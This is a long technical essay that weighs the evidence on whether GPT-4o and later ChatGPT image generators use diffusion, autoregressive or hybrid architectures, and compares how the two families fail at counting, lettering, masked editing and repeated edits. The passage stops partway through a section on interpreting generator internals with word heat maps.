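Yan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o generates images by next-scale prediction or with a hybrid in which an autoregressive network feeds a diffusion decoder. They made 10,000 pictures with a next-scale generator and another 10,000 with a diffusion head, using the same prompts from GenEval, a benchmark of short descriptions such as "a photo of two clocks". They then trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Because both sets showed the same subjects, the classifier had to rely on differences in how the pictures were rendered.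 It consistently labelled GPT-4o's pictures as diffusion, and Yan and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o combines an autoregressive network with a diffusion decoder.

The result is evidence against next-scale prediction. If GPT-4o worked much like the next-scale generator in the training set, the classifier would probably have grouped its images with that generator's. The strength of this evidence is hard to judge because *GPT-ImgEval* does not name the two generators or report the classifier's accuracy on images of known origin. The two sets of training images may also have differed in sharpness, resolution or tokeniser. With only one generator from each family, a classifier can't distinguish features of the family from those of the particular model.

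### The closed-set problem

The classifier had only two possible outputs, "next-scale" and "diffusion". Researchers call this a closed-set test. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025), a paper on tracing synthetic faces to their source, defines the closed-set task as one where every test picture comes from a generator that was available in training. An experimenter can guarantee this in a laboratory, but nobody outside the company can guarantee it for a secret product. If the product's true architecture isn't one of the possible outputs, the classifier will still output one of them.

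An example with invented numbers shows how much a "diffusion" verdict can establish. Suppose an investigator considers four designs equally likely and can roughly estimate how often the classifier would return "diffusion" for each. Bayes' rule multiplies each design's starting probability by that design's estimated chance of producing the verdict, then rescales the products to add up to 100 per cent.

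| Design (invented numbers) | Before the test | Chance of a "diffusion" verdict | Product | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive network plus diffusion decoder | 25% | 0.95 | 0.2375 | 37% |
| Pure diffusion | 25% | 0.95 | 0.2375 | 37% |
| Next-scale prediction | 25% | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 2% |
| Discrete tokens plus upscaler | 25% | 0.60 | 0.1500 | 24% |

The products sum to 0.6375, so the first design's posterior probability is 0.2375 / 0.6375, or about 37 per cent. The test nearly rules out next-scale prediction, but it cannot distinguish between the first two designs, because a diffusion model produces the final pixels in both. Discrete tokens with an upscaler also remain quite plausible, since the upscaler may be a diffusion model.

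Giving the classifier more pictures would not break the tie. The probabilities in the table are already for its result on a whole batch, and all the pictures from one product have passed through the same final stages. If those stages cause the classifier to get one picture wrong, they will probably cause the same error in the others, however many there are.

OpenAI's own statement does break the tie. Taken at face value, the word "autoregressive" rules out pure diffusion and leaves the other three designs at about 59, 3 and 38 per cent. Yan and colleagues could reasonably conclude that GPT-4o was a hybrid because OpenAI had already said it was autoregressive, which their classifier could not establish. OpenAI made no such statement about ChatGPT Images 2.0, so an investigator who got the same classifier result there would not know whether an autoregressive network plans the picture. This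 matters to a tester who wants an open model as a stand-in, because the planning network affects how a system interprets prompts.

### What a bad copy says about tokens

Yan and colleagues also tried to work out whether GPT-4o's tokens are discrete or continuous. They noticed that GPT-4o changed the lighting, colours and faces in uploaded pictures even when the prompt asked for no edits. They reasoned that discrete tokenisers are known for strong and stable reconstruction, so GPT-4o probably uses continuous tokens.

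A month later, *VTBench* (Lin, Geng et al., 2025) reported measurements that pointed the other way. It tested tokenisers alone, compressing pictures and rebuilding them without a generator, and scored the copies by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy in which ten more decibels mean a tenth of the squared error. On a hundred pictures of 1024×1024 pixels, the continuous compressors from two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, scored 38.5 and 41.5 decibels. The best discrete tokeniser, from the next-scale model Infinity, scored 37.6, and most of the others that could handle this size scored between 29 and 34. Continuous tokens therefore allow better copies than discrete ones, so poor copying would suggest discrete tokens, if it suggested either kind.

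GPT-4o's reconstruction error points to neither kind of tokeniser. Lin and colleagues asked it to recreate the same hundred pictures exactly. It scored 15.4, meaning its squared error was more than a hundred times that of the best tokeniser of either kind. Unfamiliar material can't explain this, because GPT-4o had generated the pictures itself.

The comparison is uneven, because the tokenisers only had to compress and rebuild a picture, while GPT-4o's copy passed through the whole product. One network processed the upload, a generator produced a new picture, and other stages may have enlarged or sharpened it. Any of these stages can lose detail. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4o sharpened blurry photographs, and they suspected a built-in upscaler.

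GPT-4o's handling of text suggests that it redraws a picture from an understanding of the contents. When it copied a hundred invented film posters, its pixel score was again very low, at 17.8 decibels, but it preserved the titles and slogans. Text-recognition software found a character error rate of about 2 per cent in its copies, against 4 per cent for the best discrete tokeniser. GPT-4o did much worse on pictures of densely printed academic abstracts, with an error rate of 49 per cent against 0.2 per cent for Infinity's tokenisers. A system that redraws pictures in this way would produce roughly this pattern with any kind of token.

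Yan and colleagues' second reason for favouring continuous tokens was that GPT-4o understands images well, while another research group had found that encoding images with a codebook can harm a model's understanding of them. But a product can use one encoder to read uploaded images and another representation to generate new ones, so GPT-4o's skill at understanding images is little evidence of how it generates them. GPT-4o may still use continuous tokens, but neither argument is much evidence that it does.

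### Restored text and the case for one network

Lin and colleagues also argued for their own hypothesis about GPT-4o's architecture, starting with how it handled damaged text. They uploaded a picture of text too distorted to read and asked for an exact copy. Three open editing models, including InstructPix2Pix, reproduced the illegible marks, as diffusion models tend to do, but GPT-4o returned clean, coherent sentences. When asked to transcribe the original, GPT-4o gave nearly the same sentences, although the picture contained no readable characters.

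In another experiment, Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to add a long sentence to a photo of a blackboard, and then to remove part of it. The model matched the existing handwriting in size, alignment and lighting, and filled in the board behind the words it deleted. The researchers took these results as signs that a single autoregressive network both interprets and generates images. They considered a next-scale tokeniser and a diffusion-based one, and judged the next-scale one more likely because its tokens fit more naturally into a language model's sequence.

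The restored text is good evidence that something with a language model's knowledge comes between the upload and the output, but much weaker evidence about what draws the pixels. A language model could read the damaged page, guess the missing words and pass them to a diffusion model to render. The comparison with open editors doesn't rule this out, because those editors differ from GPT-4o in both the strength of their language component and their generating method. The May 2025 version of *VTBench* said that such precise text editing is hard for diffusion models, which it described as lacking linguistic grounding. A later revision drops that sentence but keeps the preference for a next-scale tokeniser.

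Both studies propose that an autoregressive network interprets the request and plans the picture, which is also what OpenAI's description implies. They disagree about the last stage, where Yan and colleagues favour a diffusion decoder and Lin and colleagues lean towards next-scale tokens. The classifier, though flawed, is the more relevant evidence on that point because it was applied to the texture of the finished pictures. The behaviour that Lin and colleagues studied mostly depends on the earlier stages, and a hybrid with a diffusion decoder could produce all of it.

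### The whiteboard and the loading screen

Other clues came from OpenAI's website and the product itself, the most famous being a whiteboard in one of the launch pictures. According to *Image generator from GPT-4o*, an analysis by the German technology news site heise online, the board mentions "one big autoregressive transformer", and a small diagram in the lower right corner runs from tokens through a transformer and then diffusion to pixels.

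Yan and colleagues treat the diagram as a hidden hint from OpenAI, and it is probably the best clue to a hybrid design. The picture was a sample of the generator's output, and the writing on the board followed the prompt, so a person at OpenAI chose the words. But the board shows somebody thinking through a research problem, and nothing on it identifies the diagram as the product's design. "Diffusion" could also mean either the main image decoder or only a final upscaler.

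Observers have cited the loading screen as evidence for almost every theory of the architecture. Yan and colleagues considered next-scale prediction partly because they saw the picture grow sharper over time. heise online reported two phases, in which a coarse image emerged quickly from noise and a detailed one then appeared line by line from the top. The first phase would fit diffusion or next-scale prediction, and the second would fit a model that generates tokens in raster order. However, an interface can also blur a finished picture and reveal it gradually, however the generator made it.

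OpenAI's billing offers another clue. When the company began selling the generator to developers as gpt-image-1, it charged by the token, and its documentation counted a square picture as 4,160 tokens at the highest quality and 1,056 at medium. These numbers equal 64×64 + 64 and 32×32 + 32. Both would fit a square grid of tokens with one extra token to mark the end of each row, which is how a model working in raster order might lay out a picture. A next-scale model also needs tokens for all the smaller versions of the picture, so its total would normally be different. This is weak evidence against the tokeniser that Lin and colleagues preferred. However, a company can bill in any unit it chooses, and the count doesn't show what happens after the tokens are generated, so it fits a diffusion decoder as well as a plain one.

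Response time is the weakest clue to a model's architecture. Yan and colleagues found GPT-4o considerably slower than Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The cause could be a long chain of token predictions, but it could also be a larger network, busier servers, more safety checks or an upscaler. Similarly, a speed-up between versions, such as the one OpenAI advertised for gpt-image-1.5, would not show that the type of architecture had changed.

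Another objection to inferring the architecture from the look of the images, raised by heise online, is that OpenAI might have found a way to give an autoregressive model the qualities people associate with diffusion. One simple way would be to train it partly on images from diffusion models, as NVIDIA did. It is less certain that this would also carry over the faint pixel patterns a classifier uses, since the tokeniser's decoder leaves patterns of its own.

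### From naming a model to naming its family

Tracing a picture to a specific generator has become much easier. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) trained a small network of about six million parameters on 64×64-pixel patches and averaged its predictions over each picture. It identified the correct source 98.9 per cent of the time among 25 generators given the same captions. On a second collection, with images gathered from the wild and 27 generators, including closed commercial ones, its accuracy was 95.0 per cent. A version trained on some damaged pictures lost little accuracy under file compression and resizing, but more under heavy blur.

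This success makes the GPT-4o test look weaker. The network could tell the 25 generators apart even though about ten shared the same image compressor and many were closely related. Images evidently carry marks of the individual model that are strong enough to separate two versions of one design. A classifier trained on one next-scale model and one diffusion model could therefore score perfectly by learning those marks, without learning anything that holds for either family.

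A generator's family leaves some trace in its images. Most of the mistakes Livne and colleagues recorded were between related models, and when they grouped generators by the network's internal features, the groups matched known lineages. They also cite earlier work in which such fingerprints clustered by architectural design. But a lineage is narrower than a family such as diffusion, because its models descend from one another and share weights and training data as well as a method.

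They also trained the network on 17 generators, withheld ten, and used its confidence to flag pictures from unknown sources. This worked fairly well overall and worst for fine-tuned variants of known models, which the network confidently assigned to a related model. For someone investigating a secret product, that error may be less harmful than it sounds, because related models usually have the same architecture. A wholly new design is more worrying, because the training set would contain no related model to indicate its architecture.

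Much of the older research offers little help in telling diffusion models from autoregressive ones. According to *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026), few studies had tried to handle unknown generators, and most of those either concentrated on generative adversarial networks (GANs) or identified architectures instead of specific models. An investigator of closed products needs methods that identify architectures, but the leading products are no longer thought to use GANs. *SPRINT* (2025) tests attribution across families with six GANs, three variational autoencoders and three diffusion models, and has no separate autoregressive group. *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025) reports that most existing methods need retraining whenever a new generator appears.

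*IncreFA* (Qin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to inferring architecture. It presents a system that sorts generators into GAN, diffusion and autoregressive families and learns features common to each family as well as features of each model. Its benchmark covers 28 generators, but 22 are diffusion models and only two are autoregressive. Two examples are very few for learning what all autoregressive models share, especially when the family includes designs as different as raster-order and next-scale prediction.

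Comparable attempts to infer the design of GPT-Image-2 and its successors, or of Google's generators, appear to be scarce. Qin and colleagues included two Google models, Imagen 3 and Nano-banana (the nickname of an image generator in Gemini), as examples of unknown sources that their system had to flag as unfamiliar. It flagged images from unknown sources about 99 per cent of the time, but this does not show which architecture family either model belongs to. Imagen 3 would have been a useful check because Google had already described it as a latent diffusion model.

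### How to validate such a test

A more convincing version of the GPT-4o test would use several open generators of each candidate design. For GPT-4o's generator, the candidates include at least next-scale models, models that predict discrete tokens in raster order, models with a diffusion head for each token, and systems in which an autoregressive network feeds a separate diffusion decoder. For Images 2.0, they also include pure diffusion. The investigator would train the classifier on images from some generators of each design and test it on images from the others. If a classifier trained on two next-scale models recognises a third, it has probably learned something about next-scale prediction.

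All the training pictures should go through the same post-processing, with the same upscaler, final resolution, watermark and file compression. Otherwise the classifier may learn that one group of pictures is sharper or more heavily compressed. To test which stage the classifier responds to, an investigator could decode the same tokens from one autoregressive generator twice, once with the ordinary decoder and once with a diffusion decoder. If the label switches to "diffusion", the classifier is identifying the decoder. Its labels would then be useful evidence about the decoder, but they would not justify a claim about the whole system.

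Closed products whose vendors have named the architecture family would be a harder test, because they come with unknown filters and upscalers, as the real target does. DALL·E 3, Imagen 3 and the commercial FLUX.1 model could serve as diffusion examples. There are fewer autoregressive candidates, and xAI's Aurora is the obvious one because the exact design of the GPT-4o generator is disputed.

The error rates from these trials would replace the invented 0.95 and 0.60 in the table above, so the investigator could calculate how much a verdict should change anyone's opinion. The classifier would also need a "none of these" option, because OpenAI says it rebuilt Images 2.0 from scratch, and the result may have no close counterpart among open models.

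## Experiments comparing control and failure in the two families

An investigator who can't identify a generator's family from the texture of its images might look at its mistakes instead. Users have long blamed diffusion for garbled lettering and colours that leak from one object to another, and autoregression for errors that build up as the image is generated. These mistakes help identify the family only if the generating method causes them. Training data, model size and the language component also affect them, so the best evidence comes from experiments that change the method and keep everything else as similar as possible.

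### What a GenEval score mixes together

Most published comparisons rank finished models, which differ in many ways at once. A common benchmark is GenEval, which also supplied the prompts for the GPT-4o classifier test. It uses software to detect the objects in each picture and check them against the prompt. The overall score is the average across six categories: single objects, pairs, counting, colours, position, and attribute binding (giving each of two objects its own colour).

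In April 2025 Yan and colleagues reported scores of 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.80 for the autoregressive model Janus-Pro and 0.66 for the diffusion model FLUX.1-dev. LlamaGen, which is also autoregressive, scored 0.32. The models in their autoregressive group averaged 0.57 and those in their diffusion group 0.56, a difference much smaller than the spread within either group.

Some of the labels are also wrong or incomplete. HiDream-I1 has the highest score in the autoregressive group, 0.83, but the title of its technical report calls it a "sparse diffusion transformer". Transfusion and JanusFlow predict text autoregressively but generate images by diffusion or flow matching. Moving these three models to the diffusion group raises its average to 0.59 and lowers the autoregressive average to 0.53, so the diffusion group leads instead.

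The comparison would be confounded even with correct labels, because the diffusion models in the table encode prompts with a frozen text encoder, while the other group uses language models. Data and scale also differ. Janus scored 0.61 and its successor Janus-Pro 0.80, and the title of the Janus-Pro paper credits "data and model scaling". *SimpleAR* (2025) describes an autoregressive model with only 0.5 billion parameters that scores 0.59, nearly twice LlamaGen's result. The model still trails Infinity, a next-scale model, and SimpleAR's developers attribute the gap mainly to Infinity's larger training set.

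The same model can score differently in different papers. FLUX.1-dev scores 0.66 overall in Yan and colleagues' table but 0.82 in *Know, then Draw* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2026), and its position score rises from 0.22 to 0.68. The 2025 paper on BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance, lists the same higher figures and notes that a language model had rewritten the prompts. Rewording the prompts thus seems to have added 0.16 to the overall score, more than the gap between FLUX.1-dev and Janus-Pro.

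These scores are now mostly of historical interest. In Mao and colleagues' table, the diffusion models SeFi-Image-5B and Qwen-Image reach 0.88 and 0.87, and the hybrid BLIP3o-NEXT also reaches 0.87, which leaves little room to separate good models. Leaderboards based on human votes still show large gaps. According to The Next Web, ChatGPT Images 2.0 entered Image Arena with 1,512 points, 242 more than Google's Nano Banana 2. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning about 80 per cent of direct comparisons. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI raises its own bar with ChatGPT Images 2.5* reports that early rankings put both Images 2.5 models higher still. OpenAI hasn't said which family any of these models belongs to, so their success isn't evidence for either family.

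### Experiments that hold more fixed

Kilian, Jampani and Zettlemoyer (2024), in *Computational Tradeoffs in Image Synthesis*, trained diffusion, next-token and mask-filling models on the same web pictures. They matched the transformer sizes, up to about three billion parameters, and gave every model the same text embedding. For the diffusion models, they chose a compressor that lost about as much detail as the discrete tokeniser. The token-based models followed prompts significantly better than the diffusion models, and the next-token models did best. Next-token prediction also gave better pictures at small computing budgets, though the trends suggested that diffusion would catch up as budgets grew.

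Kilian and colleagues measured prompt-following by CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its caption overall but is unreliable for details such as whether a table holds three cups or four. They also encoded each prompt as a single vector, which loses much of the information about which words belong together. Their result may not carry over to generators that use a large language model to encode prompts.

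Mao and colleagues published a comparison in October 2026. They trained four generators of about 400 million parameters each and showed each one the same number of pictures. One was a hybrid that first learned to predict image tokens autoregressively and then to render them by diffusion.

| Training method | GenEval overall | Counting | Position | Attribute binding | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
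| Pixel diffusion | 61.2 | 33.8 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 62.6 |
| Latent diffusion | 57.3 | 27.5 | 38.0 | 51.0 | 64.3 |
| Latent diffusion, then pixel diffusion | 56.6 | 32.5 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 60.0 |
| Autoregression, then pixel diffusion | 65.5 | 40.0 | 51.0 | 56.0 | 71.1 |

The hybrid did best in every column, but some of its leads are small. Each category score matches a whole number of correct pictures out of 80 to 100, which suggests one picture per prompt. If so, the hybrid got 32 of 80 counting prompts right, pixel diffusion got 27, and the hybrid's lead on position was a single picture. If each picture is an independent trial, the overall lead of 4.4 points has a standard error of about 2.6. The larger lead on DPG-Bench, a test with long, detailed prompts, makes the result more convincing.

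The hybrid also had an advantage over the pixel diffusion model because its tokens came from the visual features of Qwen2.5-VL, a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model that had already learned a great deal about pictures. Mao and colleagues then kept the hybrid's training fixed and swapped in the ordinary tokeniser from Emu3.5, which is designed to reproduce pixels. The GenEval score fell by 10.8 points to 54.7, below that of plain pixel diffusion. The drop was more than twice the hybrid's original lead over pixel diffusion. The experiment supports autoregression over tokens that capture meaning, but it does not show that autoregression outperforms diffusion regardless of the tokeniser.

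Attribute leaking occurs when, for example, a prompt for a red car and a white sheep yields a pinkish sheep. In diffusion models, a plausible cause is that every patch takes information from the whole prompt while the picture is still a blur, so a colour can end up on the wrong shape. But an autoregressive model also has to match each patch to the right words. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) used small models to study the related problem of combining attributes in ways absent from the training pictures.

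In one of Farid and colleagues' tests, the models were trained on faces showing four of the eight possible combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. DiT, a diffusion transformer, could then generate an unsmiling blond man, a combination absent from its training data. MaskGIT, which fills in masked tokens from a codebook, produced a badly distorted face. To find out why, the researchers changed one design choice at a time. DiT still succeeded by the end of training when they gave it a discrete tokeniser. MAR, which fills in masked positions but generates each token by diffusion, also succeeded.

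GIVT resembles MaskGIT but predicts continuous values from a mixture of bell curves and doesn't use diffusion. It did much better than MaskGIT, and MAR improved on it comparatively little. MaskGIT-style prediction also failed when the model generated its tokens in sequence. The important difference was therefore between continuous and discrete outputs, which is not the same as the difference between diffusion and autoregression. This does not contradict Kilian and colleagues, since web pictures already contain most of the combinations that ordinary prompts describe.

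Even DiT, a diffusion model, usually failed on some new combinations of attributes when Farid and colleagues hid each attribute from it in a random 10 per cent of cases during training. Web captions omit far more. A generator from either family that mixes up colours may therefore have learned from poor captions.

Diffusion models have also become much better at counting and positioning objects. In Mao and colleagues' table, SDXL, an open model from 2023, scores 0.39 on counting and 0.15 on position, while the 2025 model Qwen-Image scores 0.89 and 0.76. In principle, an autoregressive model has an advantage in counting because it can use the objects it has already drawn to decide what to draw next, while a diffusion model must fix the number early. That advantage can't be large if a diffusion model gets about nine in ten counting prompts right.

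GenEval doesn't test negation. A prompt for "a room with no elephant" can produce an elephant because mentioning one makes it more likely to appear. CLIP-type encoders are especially weak at negation, and Alhamoud and colleagues found in 2025 that they often did no better than chance on tests of it. Negative prompts, which work with guidance in either family, are one workaround. In a commercial product, a language model may change "a table with no cups" to "an empty table" before the generator receives it, so a correct image may be due only to the rewriting.

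### Lettering and fine detail

Garbled text was perhaps the best-known fault of early diffusion models. Much of it came from the text encoder, which splits a prompt into pieces of words and may represent "bakery" as one or two codes, with no direct record of its letters. Rosanne Liu and colleagues at Google tested this in 2022 by training diffusion models with encoders that read individual characters. Spelling improved considerably, especially for rare words, even though the models still generated images by diffusion.

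NVIDIA's side-by-side crops suggest that when a discrete autoregressive model garbles small letters, its tokeniser is the more likely cause. The compressors in latent diffusion models can also damage fine detail. Kilian and colleagues trained diffusion models on several compressors and found that better reconstruction consistently improved picture quality but had less effect on how well pictures matched their prompts, especially with more training data.

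Detail lost in tokenising affects the finished picture only if the tokeniser's own decoder draws that picture. Mao and colleagues measured reconstruction with FID, a score where lower is better. Emu3.5's tokeniser scored 1.04, and the one built on Qwen's features scored 40.5. The hybrid with the Qwen-based tokeniser nevertheless followed prompts much better, because its diffusion stage drew new pixels instead of relying on the tokeniser's decoder.

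GPT-4o wrote English clearly but often made mistakes on Chinese signs, including wrong fonts and unrequested traditional characters, Yan and colleagues found. They suspected that the causes were too little Chinese training data and the greater complexity of the characters. The same architecture produced both languages, so it alone can't explain why the Chinese text was worse.

Garbled lettering is also much rarer than it was. Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) credits Google's Nano Banana Pro, released in November 2025, with finally handling text cleanly. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Image generation*, still warns of problems with precise text placement and clarity. A spelling mistake in a 2026 image is therefore poor evidence that a diffusion model made it.

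### Masks, edge maps and the GPT-4o brush

Words are a clumsy way to say exactly where something should go, so many tools also accept a mask that marks the area to change. A diffusion sampler can enforce the mask at every step:

x_t ← m · x_t(new) + (1 − m) · x_t(original)

Here m is 1 inside the marked area and 0 outside, and x_t(original) is the uploaded picture with the amount of noise that belongs to step t. The sampler keeps restoring the surroundings while it fills the marked area, so the new content can fit the original on every side. In a latent diffusion model, the final decoder can still slightly alter pixels outside the marked area.

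An autoregressive model can keep the original tokens outside the mask and predict only those inside it. But in raster order, it fills the masked area before it reaches the tokens below, so the lower edge may not fit. Training on random orders avoids this problem because the model learns to predict a token from neighbours on any side. Mao and colleagues trained the autoregressive part of their hybrid this way. Raster-order models can also receive the surrounding picture as part of the prompt.

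ControlNet (2023), the best-known method for controlling images with edge maps and body poses, adds a trainable branch to a frozen diffusion model. ControlAR (2024) brought similar control to autoregressive models by combining each image token with a code for the same position in the edge map. *D-AR* (2025) shows another way to control layout in an autoregressive model. Its tokeniser orders the tokens from coarse to fine, so the first few determine the broad arrangement. Keeping those tokens fixed and changing the label gives a different subject in a similar layout.

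Either family can therefore support local editing, but a product may not use that ability. ChatGPT's brush let users mark part of a picture, yet Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4o regenerated the whole image, which could change colours, textures and small details outside the marked area. They suggested that a diffusion stage might explain these changes, since diffusion models can struggle to confine an edit to a small region. But they also noted that ComfyUI, a tool mostly used to run diffusion models, could confine its edits. The brush's failure is better evidence of how OpenAI had built the tool than of which family the generator belongs to.

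OpenAI added an image editing option called High Input Fidelity to preserve faces, logos and other details, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out "High Input Fidelity" for more precise image editing* describes. So a setting could reduce unwanted changes without a change of model family. In gpt-image-2, the model behind Images 2.0, high fidelity became automatic.

Images 2.5 lets users place comments on a picture to request a change in one spot. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) says the model is better at changing only what the user asked for, but gives no measurements. According to its developer guide, version 2.6 adds edits guided by marks on the picture. It also adds a "complexity" setting, which controls how much the model plans before it draws. The guide recommends low complexity for focused edits and warns that higher levels can "introduce unwanted changes".

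A tester without access to the model's internals can measure how much an edit changes the area outside a mask. They upload a picture with the mask, align the edited image with the original, and average the absolute difference over all pixels outside the mask. An average near zero could mean that the generator preserved the surroundings, or that the product pasted the original pixels back afterwards, which works equally well with either family.

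### Drift over several edits

Errors also build up when a user keeps editing the same picture, because each edit starts from the flaws of the last. If each edit damages 5 per cent of the still-intact detail that should have stayed the same, only 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent, is intact after eight edits. Real damage is less regular, but it builds up in the same way.

One cause of error accumulation is exposure bias. An autoregressive model trains on correct earlier tokens but generates each new token from its own earlier ones, which may be wrong. An image editor has a similar problem if it trains on clean photographs and then edits its own output. Diffusion editors have this problem too, although people usually describe error accumulation as a weakness of autoregression.

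*EdiVal-Agent* (2025) compares requesting three changes one after another with requesting them all in a single prompt. The table gives the instruction-following score at the third edit and for the combined prompt.

| Editor | Type, as labelled in *EdiVal-Agent* | One after another | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | in-context | 38.35 | 28.78 |
| Nano Banana | in-context | 35.35 | 28.14 |
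| Qwen-Image-Edit | flow matching | 22.55 | 27.62 |
| AnyEdit | diffusion | 7.22 | 2.80 |

Qwen-Image-Edit did better when given all three requests at once than one at a time, so its trouble with successive edits probably came from accumulated errors. AnyEdit, which also belongs to the diffusion family, broadly defined, did better with one request at a time. The two closed products did too, which might reflect their architecture but could equally come from their training or the way they use the conversation.

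In an eight-edit test from *MTEdit* (2026), most systems, including closed ones, lost visual quality as the edits accumulated, and some had visible flaws in the sky by the last edit. *MTEdit* also reports that after training on better examples of successive edits, an existing editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-Causal, followed instructions better, preserved more of the picture and drifted less at all eight steps. The comparison started from the same base model, so the training data made the difference.

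Other researchers report similar gains from changing how editors are trained. *MT-EditFlow* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to whole series of edits in flow-matching models, which reduces the drop in their success rate between the first and third edit. *MT Forcing* (2026) trains hybrids of autoregression and diffusion by exposing them to their own earlier outputs and using the quality of a single edit as the target for every later one. Both papers attribute the drift to exposure bias, although they study different types of model.

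GPT-4o drifted too, though less than Gemini 2.0 Flash in Yan and colleagues' examples. When asked to recolour a chair, GPT-4o changed only its colour, while Gemini sometimes changed its shape or position. OpenAI says Images 2.5 keeps earlier changes more consistently and no longer degrades the picture over time, and makes similar claims about character and product consistency in 2.6. An independent run of eight successive edits would be better evidence than these vendor claims.

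### Seeds, variety and speed

Because a diffusion model's seed fixes all the starting noise, a small change to the prompt often leaves the broad layout unchanged. A tester can therefore replace "doctor" with "nurse" and compare two otherwise similar pictures. In an autoregressive model, the seed determines the random draw for each token. Once one token changes, every later token is predicted from a different context, and the pictures can quickly diverge. Both kinds of model can repeat a run exactly if nothing changes.

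OpenAI's developer guide lists size, quality and file format among the output options, but no seed. A tester therefore has to compare batches of pictures and estimate how often a fault occurs. If the fault appears in none of 100 pictures, its true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. OpenAI has also shut down all its GPT Image models before gpt-image-2, so nobody can use its developer service to check the published results for GPT-4o's generator.

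Guidance reduces variety in both families. For an autoregressive model, the guided probability of each token is proportional to p_c^(1+λ) / p_∅^λ, where p_c is its probability with the prompt and p_∅ its probability without. Suppose two tokens lead to different breeds of dog. Their probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent with the prompt, and equal without it. At λ = 4, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the more common breed appears 88 per cent of the time.

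Excessive guidance has somewhat different effects in the two families. A diffusion model can push its predicted pixel or latent values beyond the normal range, producing harsh, oversaturated colours. A discrete autoregressive model can only select from its codebook, but strong guidance can make it select busy patches everywhere, as in the over-textured pictures that Zhou and colleagues produced. These symptoms could help identify a model's family if testers could vary the guidance, but closed products rarely allow this.

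Kilian and colleagues quantified the trade-off between total computation and the number of sequential steps. One pass of their largest diffusion model took 4.5 trillion operations, or about 450 trillion per picture with 50 steps and guidance. The largest next-token model needed only about 7.4 trillion per picture if it stored its earlier results, but it had to make 1,024 predictions one after another. They therefore recommended next-token prediction for producing many pictures with little computation and diffusion for returning a single picture quickly.

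In a finished product, waiting times also vary with the version and settings. OpenAI says that Images 2.5 cut waiting times by up to half from 2.0, and that 2.6 is 50 per cent faster again. The faster of the two 2.6 models can finish in about six seconds at low quality, but complex prompts may take up to two minutes, according to the developer guide. Planning and quality settings account for at least some of that range.

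### One model, or a rewriter and a generator

In its 2025 system card, OpenAI attributed the GPT-4o image generator's abilities partly to its being built into the language model. The general argument is that a separate generator receives only the text a prompt rewriter produces. If a user uploads a picture of a living room and asks for "the same lamp, but on the left", that text may lose the lamp's exact shape. A single model can use the picture, the request and the earlier conversation while it draws, so it should be easier to steer.

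GPT-4o's results on WISE, a benchmark that requires knowledge of the world, fit this argument. A prompt about how an octopus behaves in danger, for example, calls for a picture with ink. Yan and colleagues reported scores of 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for FLUX.1-dev, a standalone diffusion generator. But open models that combine language and image generation did worse than FLUX, with Emu3 scoring 0.39 and Janus-Pro-7B 0.35. Putting both tasks in one model evidently isn't enough to score well, and GPT-4o's lead may come more from its scale and training.

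A good prompt rewriter can also close much of the gap. With rewritten prompts, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.82 on GenEval, close to GPT-4o's 0.84. NVIDIA's generator doubled its score on the harder GenEval2 when a separate language model planned its pictures and chose among them. Mao and colleagues used prompt rewriting for the largest version of their hybrid, even though it already contained an autoregressive network. A separate rewriter seems to work well for requests that words can express fully.

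The argument is stronger for editing, where exact shapes and textures matter, but a separate generator can also accept reference pictures directly, as MiniMax's H3-Image does. Editing quality depends on whether the visual information reaches the network that draws the picture. A fair test would give both kinds of system the same pictures and instructions, then repeat the test with only text going to the separate generator. The drop in its editing score would show how much the text left out.

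### From a failure to a family, and back

*EdiVal-Agent* also measures brightness over successive edits. Qwen-Image-Edit and several other flow-matching editors made pictures brighter, while GPT-Image-1 tended to make them darker. But FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, also a flow-matching model, was an exception. With so few models tested, steady brightening would be only weak evidence that an undisclosed editor uses flow matching.

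Most other failures are even weaker evidence of which family a generator belongs to. Wrong counts, leaking colours, bad lettering and drifting edits occur in both families, and better data or a better language component can reduce them. The plain-colour pictures that Zhou and colleagues got from autoregressive models would be more distinctive, but they appeared when the model always chose the most likely token and ran without guidance. An outsider ordinarily can't choose those settings in a closed product.

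Knowing a generator's family helps a tester somewhat in predicting where it will fail, provided the description is specific. The label "autoregressive" is not enough to predict whether a model will lose small letters. A discrete tokeniser with its own decoder is a reason to test small lettering, and raster order is a reason to check the lower edges of masked areas. The tokeniser's reconstruction errors matter much less if a diffusion network draws the final pixels.

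## Interpreting a generator's internals and removing concepts from them

A tester who sees only finished pictures has to guess why a generator fails. Someone with access to the model's weights, known as white-box access, can run the network, record its activations (the numbers it computes along the way) and alter them to see how the picture changes. Developers with the weights can also try to remove a subject from the model itself, so that they rely less on filters. The methods for both depend on the architecture, because researchers can inspect different things in a denoising step than in a token prediction.

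### Word maps in diffusion models

In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) investigated which parts of a picture each word of the prompt influences. They studied Stable Diffusion because Stability AI had released its weights, while OpenAI and Google had restricted access to DALL·E 2 and Imagen.

Stable Diffusion's denoising network contains cross-attention layers, in which each patch of the picture draws information from the words of the prompt. Each patch gives every word a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. DAAM turns them into a heat map for one word:

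1. Run the model and store the word's weight at every patch, for each denoising step, layer and attention head (one of several sets of weights that a layer computes in parallel).
2. Enlarge all these grids to the size of the picture, since some layers work at a lower resolution than others.
3. Add the enlarged grids F together over steps t, layers l and heads h, which gives the map for word k: D_k[x, y] = Σ F_{t,l,h,k}[x, y]
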